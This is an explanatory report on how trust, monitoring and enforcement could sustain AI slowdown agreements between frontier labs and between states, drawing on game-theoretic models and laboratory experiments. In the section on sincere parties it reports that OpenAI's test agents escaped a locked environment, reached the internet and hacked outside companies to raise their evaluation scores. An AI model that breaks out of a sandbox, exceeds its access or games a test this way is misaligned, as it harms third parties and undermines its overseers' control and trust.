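# Trust and monitoring in AI agreements between companies and between states

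## What trust, monitoring and enforcement each do in an agreement

AI developers and governments are discussing agreements to limit or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Each party would give up something it could otherwise do, such as training a more powerful model, on the understanding that its rivals would give it up too. The companies involved are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of other frontier developers, meaning those that build the most capable models. The states that matter most are the United States and China. Some proposals call for a full pause, while others call for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

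Several companies already say that they would hold back if the others did. In June 2026, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow or temporarily halt its work, provided that its closest rivals did the same "in a verifiable manner". In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. By mid-September, the leaders of the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month, six US companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments.

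Governments have promised less than companies. In September both Donald Trump and China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea of a slowdown, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The two countries did hold their first AI dialogue that month, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Companies and governments both have to work out what would let them believe a rival's promise to hold back.

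### One agreement between two developers

Two developers, A and B, might agree that for one year neither will start a training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computing. A training run is the process that produces a new model, and for a frontier model it can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Each developer would want the other to hold back, but each could gain by going ahead in secret. Breaking an agreement for one's own advantage, whether openly or in secret, is called defection. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

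If A and B exchange promises and do nothing else, A has only its trust in B to rely on. Trust here means A's estimate of how likely B is to keep its promise when B could gain by breaking it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which also covers liking and goodwill. How much trust A needs depends on what it would lose if B broke its promise. A might think B is 90 percent likely to comply and still refuse the deal, if a breach could put A out of business.

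Monitoring means gathering information about what the parties to an agreement are doing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a low-tech version: human inspectors inside the companies, with read-only access to internal communications, work logs, code and computing records. Suppose A and B admit such inspectors, who notice that one of B's data centres has drawn close to full power for five weeks. This doesn't yet show whether B is training a forbidden model or serving customers.

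Verification means using the information to judge whether B is complying. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors have to check both that the computing B declares is what B says it is and that B has no undeclared computing elsewhere. B could also turn the inspectors away. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation, and that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal can count as a sign that the party has something to hide.

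The judgement also has to come in time. If B starts a forbidden run in March and the inspectors establish this in July, the detection lag (the time between a violation and its discovery by the other parties) is four months, and B keeps whatever it learned during that time. A lag that is tolerable at first may later become too long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries and finds that as computing power grows during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. The same inspectors on the same schedule would then give less protection in the second year than in the first.

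Enforcement means penalizing a party found to have broken the agreement. Commentators disagree about how much monitoring is worth without it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier company take in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

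Karpf's objection is strong against an evaluator who monitors a single company and can only publish what it finds. It is weaker when two rivals have an agreement, because once A learns that B has started a run, A can punish B by starting one too, which removes some of the lead B hoped to gain. But this penalty ends the agreement, and it comes too late if A takes a long time to detect B's run. A fine or the loss of access to chips could punish B without ending the agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that if breaking an agreement leaves a state worse off than complying, caution becomes a competitive advantage instead of a disadvantage.

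So even without outside enforcement, monitoring lets A leave the agreement before it falls far behind. But if there is no monitoring, nobody knows when to impose the penalties. A still has to take on trust whatever the inspectors cannot see and the penalties do not cover.

### Sincere parties that break their word

So far the example has concerned B's motives, but B may also fail to keep a promise it made sincerely. Trust in competence is the expectation that a party is able to keep its word, which is separate from trust that it is willing to. A company can deserve much of one and little of the other.

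An incident in the summer of 2026 illustrates the difference. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts that OpenAI was testing its AI agents on a cybersecurity evaluation when they escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and told the police days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing. During those days, OpenAI could not have accurately reported what its agents were doing, even if its staff were honest. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

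The incident did not involve a forbidden training run, and one incident is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. But the same failure could break the agreement between A and B. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude now writes more than 80 percent of the company's code. If AI agents at B also design and launch experiments, B's managers could find out late that an agent had crossed the agreed limit.

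Honest parties have their own reason to want monitoring, because inspectors may discover something about a party that its own managers do not know. An honest party can therefore admit inspectors without conceding that anyone suspects it of cheating. Under Amodei's proposal, embedded evaluators would both verify that the company keeps its commitments and report incidents.

Accidental violations make it harder for A to verify B's compliance, because from outside they can look the same as secret defection. If A treats every accident as a betrayal, the agreement may collapse even though both sides wanted to keep it, but if A accepts every claim of accident, B can use that excuse to cheat. To tell the two apart, A has to learn what B's managers knew and when. Internal messages might reveal this, but a power meter will not.

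### Agreements that change what the parties do

Suppose the year passes and B never starts a forbidden run. Whether A should now trust B more depends on what B would have done without the agreement. If B lacked the chips or had never planned such a run, its clean record doesn't show how it behaves when it has a reason and the means to break the agreement. An agreement is substantive if it makes the parties act differently than they otherwise would, and shallow if it requires little or no such change. Parties can fully comply with a shallow agreement for years without anyone learning whether they are trustworthy.

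ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out Amodei's list of possible agreements between states, ordered roughly from shallow to substantive. The most feasible is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. Governments have their own reasons to avoid many of these uses. A shared requirement to test models before release would be more difficult. A "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves would be harder still, and would require a government to give up something it might badly want.

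However, an agreement that changes more does not necessarily tempt the parties more strongly to cheat. Amodei argues that slowing AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. If that is right, a speed limit could be substantive and still leave the parties with less to gain by cheating than a full pause would. It would then need less trust to hold, although inspectors might find a breach harder to recognise than a breach of a total ban.

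A conditional promise such as "We will slow down if the others verifiably do" requires nothing of the speaker until the others have verifiably slowed down, and Anthropic says the systems that could verify a slowdown do not yet exist. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business, thinks the company is promoting an option it does not plan to take. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose their statements as a bid for favourable regulation.

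Daring a company to slow down alone does not show whether it is sincere about slowing down alongside its rivals, because a sincere company may still refuse to do so alone. Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than promises. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. A company that has done this has shown that it will make sacrifices for its stated values, but not what it would do under an agreement that a rival might be breaking.

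### Three answers and a fourth possibility

Many writers on AI treaties hold that agreements between rivals have to work without trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the great powers strongly want to coordinate, but argues that any country might still break its word, because the benefits of more capable AI go mainly to whoever develops it while the catastrophic risks fall on everyone. It argues that verification makes meaningful coordination possible despite substantial distrust. Some sceptics agree that rivals distrust each other but reject verification as the solution. IGP (2026), the blog of the Internet Governance Project, argues that rival states would not welcome inspection of their advanced technology, and that nobody could enforce a pause on a powerful state even after catching it breaking the agreement. If verification can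 make up for a lack of trust, demanding agreements between rivals should last when inspection is good and fail when it is absent.

A second answer is that a few firms that know each other can rely on trust. This requires a small, close-knit group of firms that deal with each other often, hear quickly about misconduct and can all punish it. A firm that cheats could then lose the goodwill of everyone it needs. The idea comes mostly from research on merchants and small industries, and AI executives have voiced only a mild form of it. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the industry must put egos and competition aside and hinted at a coordinated plan, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like the labs to start designing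 coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. Neither proposes to do without checks, and Altman has said that OpenAI will follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators. However, when an open letter in 2023 asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months, none did. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow.

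On the third answer, trust and monitoring each make the other more effective. *Against racing to AGI* describes verification as a central means of building confidence that parties are complying. Each inspection that finds nothing wrong is a little more evidence that the inspected party is complying. Trust also helps inspection, since a party that expects fair treatment will give inspectors more access and be slower to treat an ambiguous finding as proof of cheating. Anthropic makes a similar historical claim, that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build "both the infrastructure and the trust".

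The fourth possibility is that monitoring damages trust, so adding inspectors to an agreement that already worked could make it worse. B may take the inspectors' arrival as an accusation and do only what the inspectors can check. Monitoring can also hide evidence that would build trust, because a party's compliance under inspection does not show what it would do unwatched. Inspectors can also do direct harm. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

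### Companies and states

These answers may differ between companies and states. Companies can sign contracts, and a court can make them pay for breaking one. Staff also move between companies and bring some knowledge of how their last employer behaves. Felstead cites work on cooperation between AI developers by the philosopher Amanda Askell, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Antitrust law can discourage companies from building monitoring and enforcement into a joint pause. The Sherman Act, the basic US law against cartels, forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, which courts can condemn without weighing any justification. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection would help a pause work, but would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. A pause that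 each lab decides on for itself raises little legal concern, so the law is most tolerant of the arrangement that relies most on trust. How much the law constrains the companies is disputed. Altman says that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, while Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse.

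States face no such law, and no court can make them comply. If China or the United States broke an agreement, the other could respond only with its own means and those of its allies. The stakes are military as well as commercial, so each government has more to hide from inspectors and more to fear from a rival's secret progress. Anthropic adds that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo.

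The two levels also affect each other. Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows, since a longer delay would let those projects pull ahead. That limit would apply to an agreement among American companies alone, however much they trusted one another.

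## Theory: when a promise holds without inspection

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Given each party's options and how much it values each outcome, a game theorist works out which promises a self-interested party would keep. Two classic games bear on whether developers A and B could do without inspectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, each would rather cheat whatever the other does, so a promise holds only if cheating brings retaliation soon enough. In the assurance game, each would rather comply as long as the other does, and the only obstacle is fear that the other will cheat.

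### Promises backed by retaliation

Suppose A and B decide every month whether to keep to their limit on training runs. R is what each gets when both comply, P is what each gets when both cheat, T is what a developer gets by cheating alone, and S is what it gets by complying alone. The letters stand for reward, punishment, temptation and sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T is the largest, followed by R, P and S in that order. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the payoffs look like this, with A's first:

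| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A and B play only once, A does better by cheating whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B complies, and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. B faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had complied.

Playing month after month gives each of them something to lose. Suppose each complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, and from then on cheats too. Let d be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a developer gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's, and let k be the number of months before the other side discovers the cheating. A payoff of x every month forever is worth x/(1 − d) today, and the part that arrives after the first k months is worth d^k times that. A developer that complies gets R every month, which is worth R/(1 − d).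 A developer that cheats gets T for k months and P ever after, which is worth (T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k)/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when R ≥ T − d^k(T − P), or, rearranged:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 0.5. The longer cheating stays hidden, the more a developer has to care about the future for the promise to hold:

| Months before discovery (k) | Smallest d at which the promise holds | Largest monthly chance of a final winner that it survives, if d = 0.95 |
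|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.92 | 3% |

So a promise can hold without inspectors, but only if A can discover violations some other way. For example, A may learn of a forbidden run when B releases the model or when an employee talks. Inspectors help by reducing k.

Ordinary impatience poses little threat to the promise. A firm that discounts the future at 10 percent a year has a monthly d of about 0.99, high enough for every row of the table. The bigger threat is that one side might win the race for good, ending all later payoffs. Next month's payoff counts only if the race is still going, so a developer has to multiply d by the chance that it is. With d = 0.95 and a four-month lag, the promise holds if the monthly chance of a final win is 10 percent, because 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, just above the required 0.84. It fails at 20 percent, where the product is 0.76.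 The last column of the table shows the chance at which the promise starts to fail for each lag.

Even this is too optimistic, because it treats a cheater as no more likely to win than a developer that complies. A large enough prize has a similar effect. If cheating alone were worth 20 instead of 5, the four-month promise would hold only if d were at least 0.97.

A fixed term causes a separate problem. If A and B both know that their agreement ends after month twelve, neither can lose anything by cheating in that month, so both will. That leaves no cooperation to protect in month eleven, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. An open-ended or renewable agreement avoids this, as long as both sides expect it to continue.

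A can think B is likely to keep its word even if A believes B has no scruples. But A has to believe that B cares about the future, expects the race to go on, and expects A to retaliate.

### Promises between parties that would rather comply

In the assurance game, R is larger than T, so a developer would prefer that both comply even if it could cheat without consequence. Two AI companies could be in this position if each would rather everyone move carefully than win a dangerous race. B might still cheat because it fears that A will, or because A has misjudged what B wants.

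Let p be A's trust in B, expressed as a probability. Complying is worth pR + (1 − p)S to A, and cheating is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the same comparison with different letters. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the least trust at which A will comply:

p* = (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S))

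P − S is what A loses by complying when B cheats, and R − T is what A gains by complying when B complies. If R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −4, then p* is 5/6, or about 0.83. A would therefore refuse a deal with a partner it considers 80 percent reliable, even though both might sincerely want the deal.

Inspectors who caught B early would let A resume its own work before falling far behind. If this raises S from −4 to 0, p* drops to 0.50. A developer whose trust in its rival is 0.6 would then accept the agreement with inspectors but refuse it without them. At a trust of 0.4, it would refuse either way. Monitoring complements trust in this sense, because the developer at 0.6 needs both to accept. Early detection may also reduce what a cheat gains. If T also falls from 3 to 2, p* drops further, to 0.33. The required trust would fall to zero, and monitoring would replace trust altogether, only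 if detection were so fast that A did no worse by complying while B cheated than by cheating too (S = P).

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, derive five factors that favour cooperation between AI companies, each corresponding to a term in the formula. "High trust" means a larger p and "shared upside" a larger R. "Low exposure" means a larger S, so a company loses less if others do not cooperate in return. "Low advantage" means a smaller T and "shared downside" a smaller P. Monitoring works mainly through exposure and advantage. Liability law and regulation can also reduce what a company gains by neglecting safety, without anyone learning more about its intentions.

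Trust and incentives also affect each other. If A knows that B has little to gain by cheating, A has reason to trust B more, and if B can see that A's trust has grown, B has reason to respond in kind. Askell and colleagues point out that the process can also run in reverse, with a visible loss of trust leading to further loss.

Some agreements need neither trust nor monitoring. In a pure coordination game, such as choosing a common format for incident reports, a party that breaks the agreement harms itself as well as the others. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* notes that such agreements generally enforce themselves. A limit on training runs needs one or the other, even in the assurance game, because a developer that complies alone gets the worst outcome.

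### How costly gestures build trust

Besides knowing how much trust is required, A has to estimate how trustworthy B is. Promises alone are weak evidence, since a developer that plans to cheat will make them too. Actions can be better evidence. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) shows that reassurance is possible if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. A gesture that only a trustworthy party would risk then shows that the party making it is trustworthy.

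*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives a numerical version of Kydd's model. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side, while a hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Either type gets 0 if both sides cheat and −1 if it cooperates while the other side cheats. Neither state knows which type it faces. They play two rounds, with smaller stakes in the first.

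Suppose each side thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is benign. The formula for p* implies that a benign state needs that chance to be at least 50 percent before it will cooperate at full stakes, so both sides would cheat without a smaller first round. If the first round is at between 40 and 67 percent of full stakes, only benign states cooperate in it. Above 67 percent, even a benign state is too afraid of exploitation to cooperate. Below 40 percent, a hostile state would also cooperate, because it gives up little now and can use the second round to exploit the trust it gains. Two benign states that have recognised each other in the first round can then cooperate at full stakes.

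Kydd claims that such a range exists however low the initial trust, but the first step has to be smaller when there is less trust. In this example, the range also narrows quickly as trust falls. If each side gives the other only a 10 percent chance of being benign, the first round's stakes must be between 20 and 25 percent of the full stakes, and a pair that misjudged them slightly would learn nothing or fail to cooperate. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory, the gestures worked, but less well than the theory predicts.

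For AI developers, the size of the first agreement therefore matters. A shallow agreement would not separate honest companies from dishonest ones, while a year-long pause might be too large a risk for an honest one. Delaying a single valuable model by a few weeks could fall between the two. The other side must also be able to see the sacrifice. Kydd's later work uses the example of the Soviet withdrawals from Europe under Mikhail Gorbachev, which foreign governments could observe. If B halts a training run and A cannot tell that the run existed or that it stopped, halting it does not increase A's trust. Some monitoring may therefore be necessary before trust can grow.

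### Punishing the innocent

So far, A has either known what B did or not known yet, but real evidence is often ambiguous, as when a data centre draws close to full power. The standard analysis is Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), which models a cartel. Each firm promises to limit its output but can see only the market price, not what the others produce. The price falls when a firm cheats and also when demand is weak. The firms agree that whenever the price drops below a set level, they will all abandon restraint for a fixed period and then return to it.

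In equilibrium nobody cheats, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is weak. The firms know that everyone has probably been honest, but they have to punish anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they excused every bad signal.

An example with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above shows how much false alarms can reduce the value of an agreement. Let d be 0.95, and suppose that a month of cheating sets off an alarm half the time. If a month of honest compliance also sets one off 5 percent of the time, three months of mutual cheating after every alarm are enough to deter cheating, and two honest developers average about 2.8 a month instead of 3. If the false alarm rate is 20 percent, the punishment has to last fifteen months, and honest developers average about 1.7, not much more than the 1 they would get with no agreement. At 25 percent, honest developers are accused so often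 that no punishment is long enough to deter cheating, and the promise cannot hold, even though inspectors detect cheating as often as in the other two cases.

Accidental violations by B's AI agents would count as false alarms here. Evidence of what B's managers knew would reduce these false alarms, as would a rule that treats prompt self-reporting differently from concealment, if inspectors can check the report. Askell and colleagues also recommend some forgiveness, because it can stop an error from starting a cycle of distrust. But forgiveness should be limited, because each excused alarm lowers the expected penalty for cheating.

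Who sees the evidence may matter as well as how good it is. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025), a survey of conflict models, distinguishes public misperceptions, which lead to eventual cooperation, from private ones, which can lead to conflict traps. This suggests that companies would do better with inspectors who give both sides the same findings than by each relying on its own intelligence about the other.

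### Models of an AI race

Several researchers have modeled AI development itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams.

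More enmity always makes disaster more likely in this model, and more teams usually do. Information has a less obvious effect. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 0.33 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.42 |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities have no particular reason to cut corners. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but then it probably won't win. When every team knows every team's capability, a leader with a close rival takes risks. Races with close rivals are more common than races in which every team is weak, so the risk is usually higher when teams know everything than when each knows only its own capability. The reverse can be true when enmity and μ are both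 low. With both at 0.5, the risk for two teams is 0.67 if they know everything, 0.78 if each knows only its own capability, and 0.50 if they know nothing about capabilities.

The teams in this model make no promises, and they learn how capable their rivals are, not whether anyone has broken an agreement, so the result is not an argument against monitoring agreements. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. But inspectors who check training runs could easily reveal who is ahead. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have found a similar tension in arms control, where inspection can expose a state's military weaknesses. An inspector who reported only whether each company had stayed under the limit would reveal much less.

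Evolutionary models assume that players imitate successful strategies instead of calculating carefully, so strategies that earn more spread through the population. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers need a certain number of rounds to reach supremacy in some area of AI. This number determines whether the race is short or long. Safe developers take precautions that reduce their payoff in every round. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move faster, but risk a disaster that harms only them.

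*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (The Anh Han and co-authors, 2022) added promises to a race of this kind. Developers could choose whether to commit to safety, and their peers or an institution sanctioned those who broke a commitment. This worked better than punishing all risk-taking, which could also suppress innovation that was worth the risk. The result supports letting companies choose their commitments but hardly supports leaving them unchecked, because nobody can sanction a broken promise without knowing about it.

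Whether a developer keeps its promise may also depend on its position in the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, where the unsafe choice carried a private risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. A model with four strategies, some of which depended on the opponent, reproduced the effect of changing that risk. The study attributes unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, rather than to a willingness to take risks alone. A company might therefore break an agreement it had intended to keep if it came to believe it was losing.

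### Detection lag and trust in the newest models

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have built the models closest to the agreements that companies discussed in 2026. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed, slower rate. The threshold could represent progress in alignment research. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the firms pace themselves, they advance together at the speed of the threshold and run no risk.

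When the risk beyond the threshold is low, the firms race because neither has enough to fear. When it is high, pacing can hold, and it no longer makes sense for both firms to race unconditionally. In between, pacing and racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. Both firms would prefer pacing in most of this range, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down, because a firm that slows while its rival continues to race gives up its lead.

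Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees the other's models only when they are deployed, so cheating is detected only after a lag. In the intermediate range, pacing now holds only if the lag is short enough. A firm that cheats gains a lead during the lag and keeps it after its rival finds out, unlike in the simple prisoner's dilemma. The lag can be longer when the technology is more dangerous. With a constant hazard and the other values from one of their examples, the intermediate range runs from a hazard of 0.5 to 1.0, and the longest tolerable lag is about seven times as long at 0.9 as at 0.6. At a high enough hazard, pacing can hold at any lag. They conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator.

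This result differs from the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk, because the teams in that model choose their safety level once and can never respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond in ways that hurt a rival they see speeding up. Information about a rival is more likely to help when the parties can threaten or offer each other something, which an agreement lets them do.

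*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models trust as a firm's belief that its rival is rational rather than a type that will never stop. A firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. In the paper's main numerical example, trust cannot replace monitoring when news of a stop takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average, because no amount of trust then makes it worthwhile to stop first.

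In the same example, better monitoring can also do harm. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. So little trust can be enough for firms to stop because racing is so dangerous in the example. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average, rational firms can both stop at the same moment. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they can't, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than about 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

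The agreement fails in the middle case because faster news reduces what a firm loses by waiting. Each firm prefers to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself, so neither stops. With moderately good monitoring, firms are tempted to rely on the monitoring instead of on each other's promises. This differs from the usual explanation of how monitoring damages trust, which is that people take offence at being watched. The harm is confined to part of the range, and at higher levels of trust, improving the monitoring does not destroy the agreement.

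### Which game the developers are in

Whether this favours a trust-based agreement depends on the payoffs, which the modellers choose. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is not in a developer's own interest, because the benefits of winning may be overestimated and racing makes opponents more likely to race. The paper disputes the common assumption that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. If its argument is right, the race is closer to an assurance game, and the parties need reassurance more than threats.

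AI executives' statements fit the assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. However, an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same, since a developer that intends to cheat gains the most when others stop. A model cannot settle which game the developers are in. It can only show how much trust or how short a lag would be enough for given payoffs, and nobody has measured T or S for a frontier developer.

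Most of the models above assume two identical parties, but real parties may value the outcomes differently. One company might fear disaster more than losing to its rival, while the rival thinks the danger is exaggerated. Adding a third developer to an agreement gives everyone another party to watch, and a punishment aimed at one cheat may hurt a company that complied.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge further simplifications in their analysis. Real companies cooperate to different degrees, may defect without intending to, and may not agree on what counts as a breach. A developer that spends a little less on safety testing each month never reaches a point where it has clearly cheated, so its partners may never know when to retaliate.

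Where both racing and pacing are equilibria, the mathematics does not determine which one the parties will reach. Each party does what it expects the other to do. Experiments can test whether a spoken promise is enough to shift those expectations or whether people need to see a penalty first.

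## Laboratory experiments on promises, sanctions and control

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether promises need penalties. The researchers gave groups of people a shared resource that they could overuse, and varied whether they could talk, fine each other, or both. In the title, a covenant is a promise, and the sword is the power to punish whoever breaks it.

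Each group had eight members. In every round, each member received 25 tokens and divided them between an investment with a fixed return and the shared resource, which paid less per token the more the group put in, much as a fishery does when too many boats work it. The group earned most if its members put in 36 tokens between them. Standard theory predicts that self-interested members will put in 8 each, or 64 in all, and so earn 39 percent of the best possible result. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, reports what the groups actually earned:

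| What members could do | Yield, as a share of the maximum | Yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, and fine under a rule set by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, and fine under a rule the group voted for | 93% | 90% |

Nobody enforced the members' agreements, and each member made the next decision alone and anonymously. A single conversation still more than doubled the yield, and talking before every round raised it further. Members broke their agreements 25 percent of the time after one conversation and 13 percent of the time when they talked before every round.

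When members could fine each other but could not talk, they imposed fines far more often than theory predicts, even though they had to pay a fee each time. They mostly fined heavy users of the resource. Overuse fell, but the group lost more to fees and fines than it gained from lower use.

Groups that talked and then voted for fines did best, breaking their agreements only 4 percent of the time. The groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, so this doesn't prove that voting for a rule makes people obey it. It is also unclear how much fines add to regular conversation. Groups that talked once and had a system of fines set by the experimenters kept 67 percent, slightly less than groups that talked before every round and could not fine anyone.

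All of these groups had some monitoring, though. Members who could only talk learned the group's total after each round, so they knew whether someone had cheated but not who. Members who could fine each other also saw what each numbered participant had invested. The experiment therefore shows that trust, helped by some scolding, can replace penalties, but not that it can replace monitoring. If A could see the total computing that its rivals devoted to training each month, it would have much of what it wants from inspectors.

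Later experimenters have mostly agreed that talk does more than fines. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that fines raised neither cooperation nor yields, with or without talk, and that talk was significantly more effective. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that Ostrom and others reached a similar conclusion with a more lifelike game, in which participants steered avatars around a screen to collect tokens. Kingsley (2015), however, found that people who could punish cooperated more but earned significantly less than people who could not.

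### Why talking helps

Talking seems to do more than help people work out the best plan. Ostrom reports that when another researcher, Moir, told participants the best plan, their behaviour changed for only one round. They apparently also needed to hear each other agree to it.

Participants may also have needed to judge whom they could trust. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) separated three ways that face-to-face talk could increase cooperation: by making people feel closer, by letting them make promises they would dislike breaking, and by letting them judge whether the other person is cooperative. Talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and about 74 percent of that increase came from judging the other person.

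Two reviews have pooled experiments on how talking affects cooperation. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) covered 35 years of experiments and found that talking raised cooperation by 40 percentage points or more. Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 results and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. This means the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84 percent of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face talk but only 0.46 for written messages. Balliet also found that talking helped more in larger groups.

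Communication seems to help less when people can express less. People who could only announce a number, the amount they might contribute, cooperated hardly more than people who could not communicate at all. A published limit on training runs is more like an announced number than a conversation, so public pledges probably help less than the results for face-to-face talk suggest.

### Penalties work better with trust

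The poor results for fines seem to conflict with two famous papers by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000, 2002), which showed that people will pay to punish free riders and that contributions rise when punishment is possible. Balliet and Van Lange (2013) describe the usual version of the game in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*. Four people each receive 10 units and decide how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among them. Each then learns what the others gave and can pay 1 unit to deduct 3 from any of them.

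If all four players give everything, each ends up with 15 units. A player who keeps everything while the other three give everything ends up with 21.25. If those three each pay 1 unit to punish the free rider, the free rider drops to 12.25, less than cooperating would have earned. Punishing also costs the punishers money, so a purely selfish person would never punish a stranger in a single encounter, but many people do, which is why the threat works.

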